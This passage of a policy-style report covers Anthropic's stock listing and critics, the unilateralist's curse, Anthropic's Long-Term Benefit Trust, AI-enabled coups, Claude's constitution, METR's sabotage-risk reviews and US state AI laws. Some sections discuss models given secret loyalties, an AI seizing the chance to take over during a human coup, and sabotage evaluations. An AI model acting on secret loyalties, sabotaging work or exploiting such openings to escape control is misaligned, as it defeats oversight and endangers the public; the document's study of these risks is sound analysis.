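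Four of Calvin's nine complaints were about speed. Anthropic had started a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on computing to accelerate its own AI research, and said that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down.

Anthropic told investors much the same thing Calvin had complained about. The company wrote in the filing for its stock market listing, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, that "each new version of a Claude model directly accelerates development of the next". It added that Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Investors would read this as a competitive advantage, but Amodei had given the same process as his first reason for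 alarm.

The company's shares began trading in the third week of November, in what AFP called a record-setting debut, and by 25 November they had dipped below their first-day price. That month Amodei published his second essay on pacing, which proposed that the law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some way to set the pace of the whole frontier. He said Anthropic had begun to follow these principles voluntarily.

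Some people read the September essay as marketing for the listing, and the timing fits, but a company about to sell shares doesn't usually say that its industry should grow more slowly. The listing matters more for future decisions to delay a release. Anthropic still has its unusual governance, including the trust that helps choose its board, but a delay like the one with Mythos would now cost public shareholders money, and they would see the loss in the share price within hours.

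### The MisAnthropic Statement

Critics used the listing to attack Anthropic's reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says the company uses safety as a brand to attract investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and rejects the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

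About 90 people had signed it, and they agree on very little else. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the Nobel laureate in economics Oliver Hart and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Soares, Tegmark, Leahy and the leaders of PauseAI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, best known for wanting AI to develop faster. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, signed alongside Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism. Some signatories have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company.

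The list of signatories can't support any particular remedy, since some of them want a halt to frontier AI and others would hate one. It is better evidence for Ngo's warning about the backlash against people who gather power. The accusations vary in strength. Anthropic's own filing supports the charge that it is racing, and the leaked draft gives some support to the charge about lobbying. The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published its new policy. On the charge that safety is a brand, Amodei openly says that Anthropic's practices attract staff. He thinks this is how the race to the top works, while the signatories think it gave the company power it shouldn't have.

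In the same month, Amodei responded to an Axios report that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should eventually surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), the report mentioned an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei said it was absurd to suggest that he believed this. He distinguished between letting AI govern people and letting it do tasks such as driving a car, and Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

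An old slide is weak evidence of current plans. A harder question is what Anthropic would do with superintelligence if it built it first. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks neither Anthropic nor its rivals have a workable plan for keeping people in charge of AI much more capable than humans. Not building it is the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad.

### A letter from a former employee

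Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. He resigned in about August 2026, partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. He believes that Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

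He thinks their altruism is part of the problem. People who believe that their company will do more good than its rivals have a moral reason to keep it ahead, as well as a commercial one. Each compromise on safety then becomes easier to justify, and any decision that might lose the company its lead needs very strong reasons. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any research that made AI more capable. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

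Zarkesh gives recent examples, which 杨 (2026) summarises in *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* for the Chinese news site DoNews. One is the weaker pledge to pause. Another is zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps no record of what a customer sends. The company decided to abandon it and then reversed the decision, which Zarkesh attributes to competitive pressure. He also thinks Anthropic's progress pushes OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and that its hard line on China makes international cooperation harder.

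Zarkesh's most original point is that wanting to win affects how people judge their rivals. In November OpenAI published figures on how much its pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, had improved over time. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, says OpenAI asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the figures to measure the pace of progress. Zarkesh says people at Anthropic are inclined to see this as a competitive tactic, because if OpenAI were sincere about safety, they would have to ask whether the world still needed Anthropic to stay ahead of OpenAI.

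This is a serious problem for the race to the top. Anthropic wants its rivals to become more responsible, but every sign that they have done so weakens its reason for racing them, so its staff have a motive to overlook the signs. Zarkesh says he didn't realise how much this had shaped his own thinking until he left. His account of other people's motives is still only his impression, and after hundreds of conversations with outsiders he may have absorbed their biases in turn. He credits Anthropic with important alignment research, with admitting outside evaluators and with postponing the pretraining of its next model, which a company that only cared about winning would have reason to avoid.

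### Whether to stop alone

Many of Anthropic's critics want the company to stop building frontier AI even if nobody else does. Scott Alexander, who argued in 2022 for staying on good terms with the AI companies, opposed this strategy in *Against SURA* (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). As Mowshowitz quotes him, its supporters hold that AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop, that employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI whatever their rivals do.

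Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Plan C is everything people might do without a pause, and he expects a large share of humanity's chances to come from it. Under Plan C, it matters a great deal whether people who understand the danger work at the leading companies. If they all leave, the companies will keep racing. Alexander also believes that quitting would make a pause less likely.

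Mowshowitz grants that the world should prepare for both plans, and that the AI companies would become more dangerous if every careful person left. But most people are deciding whether one employee or one company should stop, and he expects a single departure or halt to help the campaign for a pause. A public resignation attracts attention, as Coxon's did, while the company loses only one worker. Coxon is a favourable case, though, because he resigned weeks after people learned about the Hugging Face attack, and few other resignations have drawn as much attention.

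Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds. He thinks building something that might kill everyone is wrong by ordinary moral rules, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway. He accepts that a person might weigh the harms and benefits and build it regardless, but he doesn't think this would make it innocent. His position is similar to Walzer's.

Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree most about how hard alignment is. Alexander puts the chance of doom at 25% and thinks a very good version of Plan C would work at least 90% of the time. He expects researchers to keep models under control with a series of stopgaps until AI can take over alignment research. Mowshowitz thinks this might be possible, but in *The Curve Bends You* he calls it close to the worst plan available, because an AI's mistakes would pass to its successors and grow. Oliver Habryka, who took part in the same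 exchange, found it "incredibly wild" to rely on solving the problem alone with an expected lead of 6 to 12 months.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the effect of these estimates. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of agreeing to a pause, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving if it does, and Anthropic could raise the chance of a pause to 15% by stopping. An optimist thinks that without a pause, humanity has a 75% chance of surviving if Anthropic continues and a 70% chance if it stops. By the optimist's estimates, stopping lowers the overall chance of survival from 77% to about 74%. A pessimist who estimates 10% and 9% instead thinks stopping raises it from 18.5% to about 22%. The pessimist has little to lose if Plan C gets worse, because it was probably going to fail. But if Alexander is right that stopping makes a pause less likely, both should want Anthropic to continue.

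The case for Anthropic staying in the race also depends on its rivals being clearly worse. If OpenAI would be almost as careful in the lead, the loss optimists expect from Anthropic's exit nearly disappears, while the benefit of having one fewer company in the race remains. OpenAI's recent promises therefore weaken the case if they are sincere and strengthen it if they are not.

Some of these disagreements are narrower than they sound. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* describes a conversation with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, of Anthropic, about the chance that safe superintelligence requires a pause of ten years or more. The author assumed 15% and Hatfield-Dodds about 5%, and they agreed that this difference was a crux of their dispute. At 5%, the author would have been unsure whether to worry more about extinction or about people misusing AI. Neither figure was measured,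 and a strategy that could affect everyone alive may depend on the difference between them.

### What would count against Anthropic

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz can't see why Amodei is confident that it can be done, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Anthropic could answer by publishing in advance which test results would make it stop, and by letting its outside evaluators announce when a model produces them. If the evaluators reported such a result and Anthropic carried on because OpenAI was close behind, its lead would not be making AI safer.

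Whether rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices is easier to check. Anthropic could name its most burdensome practices now, and in two years outsiders could see which ones rivals had adopted without a law requiring them. The race-to-the-top argument would be much weaker if rivals had adopted only the easy ones, or if Anthropic had dropped the burdensome ones to keep up. On policy, the test is whether Anthropic still supports the five principles, including limits on its own speed, when a bill containing them is close to passing, and whether its private drafts match Amodei's essays.

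The share price will be another test. Anthropic held back Mythos when its shares were privately held and it believed it was months ahead. The next time it has a dangerous model and a smaller lead, every shareholder will see any delay, and will also see a decision not to delay if the evaluators are free to report what they found.

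## Rules of self-restraint proposed between 2016 and 2026

People worried about AI have proposed several checks on themselves, including Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. Three Oxford researchers proposed one of the earliest, which was meant for people who already have good motives.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but one person who thought it was a good idea was enough to cause the damage.

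Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this story in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a general problem. Suppose any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. The most optimistic of them effectively decides for all, and that person's estimate is usually too high.

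In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Someone will wrongly go ahead if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability *p* of about 16%. The chance that at least one of *n* independent people goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

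For five people this is 58%, and for ten it is 82%, although nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

Founding an AI company is a step of this kind. A few rich people could start OpenAI in 2015 without anyone else's agreement, and people who expected it to cause a race had no way to stop them. The opposite problem arises when any one person can block an action. If five safety officials each had a veto over a release whose true value was +1, at least one of them would wrongly block it 58% of the time.

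Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" for cases where any one of several people can act without the others' agreement. The action is then too likely to happen, because one person who overestimates its value is enough. Under the principle, each person should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel this bias. They can start by sharing what they know, but that takes time, some people will still disagree, and the information may itself be dangerous.

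They can also correct their own estimates, much as experienced bidders at an auction offer less because the winner has probably overestimated the prize. Each person asks what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In a version of the model where true values vary around zero, each of four people should act only if their estimate is above 1. This rule cuts the chance that one of them takes the harmful step from about 50% to 9%, while a good step with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise argues against treating the curse as a flaw that affects every group of agents, however they reason.

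The remaining remedy is for people to think independently but defer to the group when they act. They can follow existing laws or customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In the five-person example, a majority would wrongly approve the harmful step only about 3% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety guidelines. The conference agreed on them the following February.

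These figures depend on people making independent mistakes. Advocates who read the same essays and rely on the same donors probably make many of the same mistakes. If all five people always made the same mistakes, they would take the harmful step 16% of the time, whether or not they voted.

It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among frontier labs would exclude everyone who refused to start one because they feared the consequences, and the billions of people the labs' decisions affect.

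### When the consensus is wrong

Deference can also protect a mistaken consensus. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives Galileo, Harriet Tubman and the medical reformer Ignaz Semmelweis as further examples of people who did good by acting alone. It argues that society already discourages dissent through punishment, loyalty and lost promotions, so another rule favouring conformity would mostly slow progress.

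Bostrom and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They suggested that people remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. They also accepted that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when the pressure to conform was stronger. One reader of the critical essay thought the present was different because a new technology could now end everything, whereas if the machine gun's inventor had held back, somebody else would soon have invented it. Another replied that people in any age could say their own time was different.

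*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a more useful way to decide when to worry about the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the dangers. The curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technology. Armstrong thought future AI combined all three. By this standard, an advocate should be much more reluctant to start an AI company than to reveal an unfair contract. Even if Kokotajlo was wrong to refuse to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, his refusal could do little lasting harm to anyone else.

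Nobody enforces the principle of conformity. According to the critical essay, people tend to invoke it to stop someone else. Anthropic's founders started their company five years after the paper appeared, without a vote among the people who feared a race. Amodei's 2026 proposal that companies agree on a pace of development is closer to what the paper recommended, but it does not bind him until others join.

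### Spreading power within the movement

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to the study of human extinction, whose followers value survival largely because it could lead to a vast, technologically advanced civilisation. Cremer and Kemp argued that most people don't share these values and that a small group shouldn't make policy for humanity based on them, so they wanted far more people to have a say.

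Cremer and Kemp were especially worried about emergency powers. Governments often use a threat to justify escaping normal oversight, which they call the "Stomp Reflex", and extinction is the largest threat of all. The United States gave the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack because of the danger of nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp also criticised Bostrom, who had discussed preventing some disasters through worldwide surveillance, with everyone wearing a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. An aspiring autocrat could exploit such a proposal, whatever Bostrom intended.

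Some of Cremer and Kemp's evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. But governments that are coping badly may be more likely to use emergency powers, and natural disasters are a poor guide to AI. Cremer and Kemp also asked why researchers so rarely considered banning dangerous technologies, a question that many advocates have since taken up. But if a small team could build dangerous AI in secret, enforcing a ban might require some of the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp feared.

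The paper called for a more diverse field, more democratic policy recommendations, and attention to the risks that come from trying to reduce risk. Cremer also proposed that the effective altruism movement break up its large funding bodies, protect whistleblowers, pay for critical research, publish how it made funding decisions, and give more people control over them.

According to Cremer, more than 20 people reviewed the paper over 28 drafts. She said some senior scholars tried to prevent its publication because they feared it would offend funders, while others disagreed respectfully and helped improve it. MacAskill wrote that he was sorry about her experience and generously offered to fund serious criticism of the movement's ideas, though the same people would still have decided which critics to pay.

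In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, about ten effective altruists anonymously published a critique of more than 20,000 words, most of them written before the collapse. They thought the movement welcomed technical corrections but discouraged criticism of its leaders and basic assumptions. An essay entered in a competition for such criticism had warned about conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the essay won nothing. The group also complained that one of the movement's funds had made grants to housemates and friends of its grant-makers, which the fund had disclosed in 2019.

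The proposed remedies included finding more donors and testing grant lotteries, in which reviewers would remove dishonest or plainly poor proposals and then choose among the rest at random. A critic with a sound proposal would have the same chance as a friend of the grant-maker, so applicants would have less reason to withhold criticism.

Defenders of the existing system replied that the money belongs to its donors and that the movement has no right to vote on how they spend it. Another reply was that shared beliefs help people get things done, because people who disagree about whether slowing AI is good can't easily run a campaign together. Some readers thought effective altruism was unusually open to criticism and asked for more examples of critics who had suffered for speaking out.

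The point about ownership is right, but it also explains why these reforms are so hard to carry out. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* lists adopting Cremer's recommendations among the possible remedies, but only the donors could give up their own control. Anthropic's stock market listing may create many new donors. But if most of them made their money at Anthropic, researchers who want to criticise the company could face much the same problem as before.

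### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic accepted a limit on its investors' control in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company describes five trustees who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. Their power was to grow in stages. After the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust made up a majority of its board.

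The trust therefore has considerable formal power, because a majority of the board can replace a chief executive or refuse to approve a plan. It also advises the company on reducing the risks of AI. But the trustees can't order Anthropic to hold back a model. They have to choose directors who will do it, and those directors have to withstand the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board.

A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required majority grows over time, as Anthropic's models become more powerful. The article describes this power as a failsafe that protects stockholders, and the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

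*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warns that the full trust agreement might show that the trustees have no real power. It also questions who can enforce the agreement. The published description gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but doesn't mention the public, whose interests the trustees are supposed to protect.

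Some kind of override is sensible, because five unelected people whom nobody could restrain would themselves be a danger. But stockholders are a poor choice to hold it, since a delay that protected the public could cost them money. OpenAI's arrangement with California's attorney general is better in this respect, because it involves an elected official.

The trustees also choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, so the company has some influence over who supervises it. Later trustees have included Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. The trust therefore depends less on effective altruists than it did in 2023. It has not yet had a public fight with the company's management, so nobody knows whether it would keep its power in one.

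### Rules against a coup

The trust gives people a say over a company that might one day need very few employees. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. A would-be dictator normally needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and they can stop him if enough of them refuse. An AI workforce could replace them. Similarly, the threat to resign that saved Altman's job would be much less effective if AI did most of a company's work. A board trying to remove a chief executive could also no longer count on the staff to support it.

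Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the research group's summary of its own report, identifies three sources of danger. Leaders could make AI workers loyal only to themselves. Someone could make a model secretly loyal to one person while it appeared to serve everyone. Or a few people could keep sole access to the most dangerous AI abilities, such as designing weapons or attacking computer systems.

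The report recommends that AI companies make and enforce rules against such misuse, inspect their models for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The people who would have to adopt these rules are among the most likely to break them. Forethought's list of probable plotters begins with the leaders of frontier AI projects and heads of state. The rules are therefore most useful where companies and governments can restrain each other, as when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance.

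Sharing the systems also creates a risk, as the unilateralist's curse shows. If only one group can use a dangerous ability, it may seize power, but the more groups that have the ability, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it. The safest arrangement would probably let several groups inspect what a system is doing without letting each use it however it likes.

A commenter in the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would also make an AI takeover more likely. The plotter would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to supervise it, so a model with aims of its own would have an excellent opportunity to take over. If so, advocates who fear a loss of control have a strong reason to support rules against coups, even if they trust the people now running the companies.

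### What Claude should refuse

Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Carlsmith joined the company to help write, instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic wants Claude to act like one of the many people whose cooperation a seizure of power has traditionally required.

Claude has to apply this rule itself, and Anthropic trains Claude. The company admits that the model's behaviour may not always match the constitution. It also tells Claude not to resist retraining, even after refusing to take part in serious misconduct. Executives who wanted an obedient model could therefore try to train one. Claude's refusal might slow them down and give other employees time to notice, but it couldn't stop them.

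Anthropic can also rewrite Claude's constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz points out that the company doesn't say who may change it or who must approve a change. He thinks it would be too early to make the constitution hard to amend, and that is a reasonable view of something so experimental. But Anthropic could keep that flexibility and still publish every change with the name of whoever approved it.

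Other critics object to the word "constitution". An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the word makes the document seem more legitimate than it is and obscures who controls the model. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, gives Anthropic more credit for openness, noting that the company even disclosed that its own interests generally take precedence over users'. Both are right, because publishing a rule lets outsiders criticise it but gives them no power to change it.

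*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, applies a similar objection to Claude's military use. It reports that the military kept using Claude after a US government ban because it had built Claude too deeply into classified systems to remove it quickly. The article praises Anthropic's resistance to the government, but argues that legislatures and the public should decide whether AI may select bombing targets, since a rule that depends on one chief executive's courage can disappear when that person leaves.

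### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't tell from a published constitution whether a model follows it or has a secret loyalty. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could help check this.

The nonprofit METR, formerly ARC Evals, had already tested parts of this idea. In early 2026 it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage. Anthropic let METR read the unredacted text, and METR described the public version's redactions in its reviews. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk and found the evidence generally clear, though it wanted more analysis in some places.

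METR then ran a larger trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets a company protect its trade secrets while making it harder to hide bad news. But METR can vouch only for what it has seen, and a company could withhold information from METR too.

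An evaluator who works inside the company for a while should be harder to mislead. Wiblin (2026) mentions in *Landmark new METR report* that an outside tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. If the companies keep their September promises in full, this kind of access will become routine.

No outside body enforces the arrangement. An evaluator can warn people about a model but can't stop its release, and a company that dislikes the warning can choose not to invite the evaluator back. METR's staff had earlier tried to correct the belief that METR was the official overseer of the leading companies and would raise the alarm if necessary. A law could fix much of this by guaranteeing evaluators access and the right to publish their conclusions.

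Independence is also difficult in such a small field. METR grew out of Christiano's research centre, and Christiano now sits on the nonprofit board that supervises OpenAI, one of the companies METR has evaluated. These ties are a good reason to have several evaluators with different funders and backgrounds, though they don't make METR's findings wrong. Armstrong described a similar weakness among researchers who had made flu viruses more dangerous. When outsiders questioned the safety of their work, the researchers relied partly on reviews by colleagues with closely related priorities.

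### Judging a seat, a fellowship and a gift

Ngo advised advocates to seek legitimacy, and these proposals suggest three questions for testing it: how someone gained power, who can take it away or overrule its use, and who can see what the holder does with it. Anthropic gives Claude similar questions for judging attempts to gain power. Someone who passes the test can still make terrible decisions, but other people will have a better chance to notice and correct them.

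Christiano's board seat is strongest on openness, because he published his reasons for joining. OpenAI's nonprofit chose him lawfully but gave the public no say. The seat is weakest on accountability, because the people he is supposed to protect can't remove him. They could judge him more easily if the safety committee published its decisions, including any requests for delay that the company refused.

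The way Open Philanthropy got its earlier seat on the same board is harder to defend, because the seat came with a grant. Open Philanthropy's frank disclosures helped outsiders criticise the arrangement but gave them no way to overturn it.

A Horizon fellowship in Congress is more accountable than either board seat. An elected member decides whether to accept the fellow and whether to follow the fellow's advice, and voters can remove the member. The main problem has been a lack of openness, which Horizon could easily reduce by requiring fellows to name their funders in their email signatures and when they meet lobbyists. Making the process fair would be harder, because groups with different worries about AI, such as bias or lost jobs, may not be able to afford to place their own experts.

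Political donations do worse on this test. Bankman-Fried's donations of customers' money fail every part of it. Anthropic's $40 million donation to Public First's nonprofit was far more respectable, and Anthropic's role is public. But the nonprofit can keep its other donors secret, and voters can reject a candidate but have no power over the people who paid for the advertisements. Donors who want to pass the test could give only to groups that name all their funders and say in their advertisements that AI is the reason for the spending, though this might win fewer votes.

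## How much influence was gained between 2015 and 2026

AI safety advocates first raised money and hired staff, some of whom took posts in companies and governments. There they tried to get officials and executives to take catastrophic risk seriously, hoping this would lead to binding rules and safer behaviour by developers. Money and staff are the easiest of these gains to measure, but they reduce the danger only if they lead developers to behave differently.

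Advocates disagree about which of their successes are only gains in power. In 2023 Scott Alexander published a list of effective altruism's achievements, 11 of them about AI. One reader classed 3 of the 11 as people getting into positions of power, and another classed 8 that way. They differed on cases such as persuading OpenAI to let outsiders test its models, which could count as a safety measure or merely as access.

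### Money, people and posts

In 2014 two research institutes, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, did almost all the work on AI safety and together spent $1.75 million. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts the field's spending at $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The figures cover organisations that explicitly tried to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. Spending by companies is a rough estimate, based on $300,000 per researcher.

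In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone published about $400 million in grants for AI safety and related work, roughly 120 times what the whole field spent in 2015. The comparison is loose because the 2015 figure is spending while the 2025 figure is one donor's grants, and because "AI safety" now covers more subjects. Even if only half of those grants would have met the older definition, that half would be about 60 times the 2015 spending.

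The number of people working on AI safety grew more slowly. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) cites earlier estimates of about 30 researchers in 2017, 50 working full-time on technical safety in 2020, and fewer than 100 in 2021. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* puts the number working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, including in policy and advocacy, at about 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. By September 2025, a count of staff at more than 110 organisations had reached about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. Readers found that this count omitted many Chinese groups and credited a Cambridge centre with 25 people when perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks.

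Spending can also grow faster than useful work. AI Impacts pointed out that a researcher who left a thinly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could cost ten times as much without achieving ten times as much.

Advocates deserve most of the credit for building their field, since they persuaded the donors and trained many of the recruits. The AI boom also helped, and the field may come to depend on it for income. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, for all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. A crash in those shares would leave less money for outside scrutiny, possibly when struggling companies were most tempted to cut corners.

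Positions are harder to count because people disagree about which ones matter and who qualifies as an advocate. Open Philanthropy had one seat on OpenAI's board in 2017, and by late 2026 advocates held positions at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American testing institutes. These appointments are easy to verify, but it is usually hard to tell what effect they had.

### Attention in Congress

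AI safety, which occupied two small institutes in 2014, is now on the agenda of the US Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists frontier model safety among the main issues for the Congress that meets in January 2027. It describes proposals ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, with some support in both parties.

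Advocates had warned about these dangers for years, so they had bills and experts ready when politicians became interested. But politicians would have paid attention to AI without them once it began to affect jobs and electricity supplies and broke into companies' computers. Attention also may not lead to laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

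### Who wrote the rules, and who weakened them

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in 2024. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down, and it would have let the attorney general sue them. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the group now called Encode AI. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it helped write the bill and campaigned for it.

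After Anthropic asked for changes, Wiener removed a proposed state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Amodei wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings. Advocates therefore influenced both sides of the negotiation, since Anthropic, which was founded by people who feared AI, helped to soften the strongest state bill of its time.

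Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Encode AI was again a sponsor, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The bill drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto. Cuéllar, who later became an Anthropic trustee, was one of the group's leaders. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits before the final vote, and the law gives officials no general power to block a release.

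New York's RAISE Act was also weakened. Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote a bill that would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The changes removed that ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

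Illinois's SB 315 restored part of what California had dropped. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois requires safety audits and that California adopted laws in October 2026 for validating AI auditors. Advocates had long wanted audits, but by then governors and legislators had several AI security incidents to respond to, so the advocates' contribution is harder to judge.

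The European Union's rules are stronger. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, and the European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a model. Transformer credits safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies with championing the Act's requirements for transparency and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties for general-purpose models with self-regulation, partly to protect European AI companies, but the European Parliament resisted. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who fears the technology could cause human extinction, later chaired one of the groups that wrote the code of practice for complying with the duties. The EU has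 since postponed other parts of the Act, mainly rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

These laws are the advocates' clearest gains outside their own field. The sponsorship of the California bills is unusually good evidence of who helped write them. The American laws mostly force companies to disclose what they are doing. Disclosure may change how companies behave, particularly if employees, courts or voters act on it, but the laws are too recent for anyone to have measured this effect.

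### Washington and the states

After the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws, Trump tried to weaken those laws by executive order. His December 2025 order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

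The White House also opposed particular bills. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives and a former Google sales manager, introduced HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called it "unfixable" in February 2026. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration stopped the bill, but Fiefia's political career survived. In June he beat a sitting Republican state senator in the primary with 69.5% of the vote.

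In Congress, supporters of state regulation gained ground in the same year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that Obernolte and Trahan wanted to suspend many state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought their draft did too little about advanced AI. More than 200 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the suspension. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would still have stopped states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements. On 19 November, after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let states keep stronger laws.

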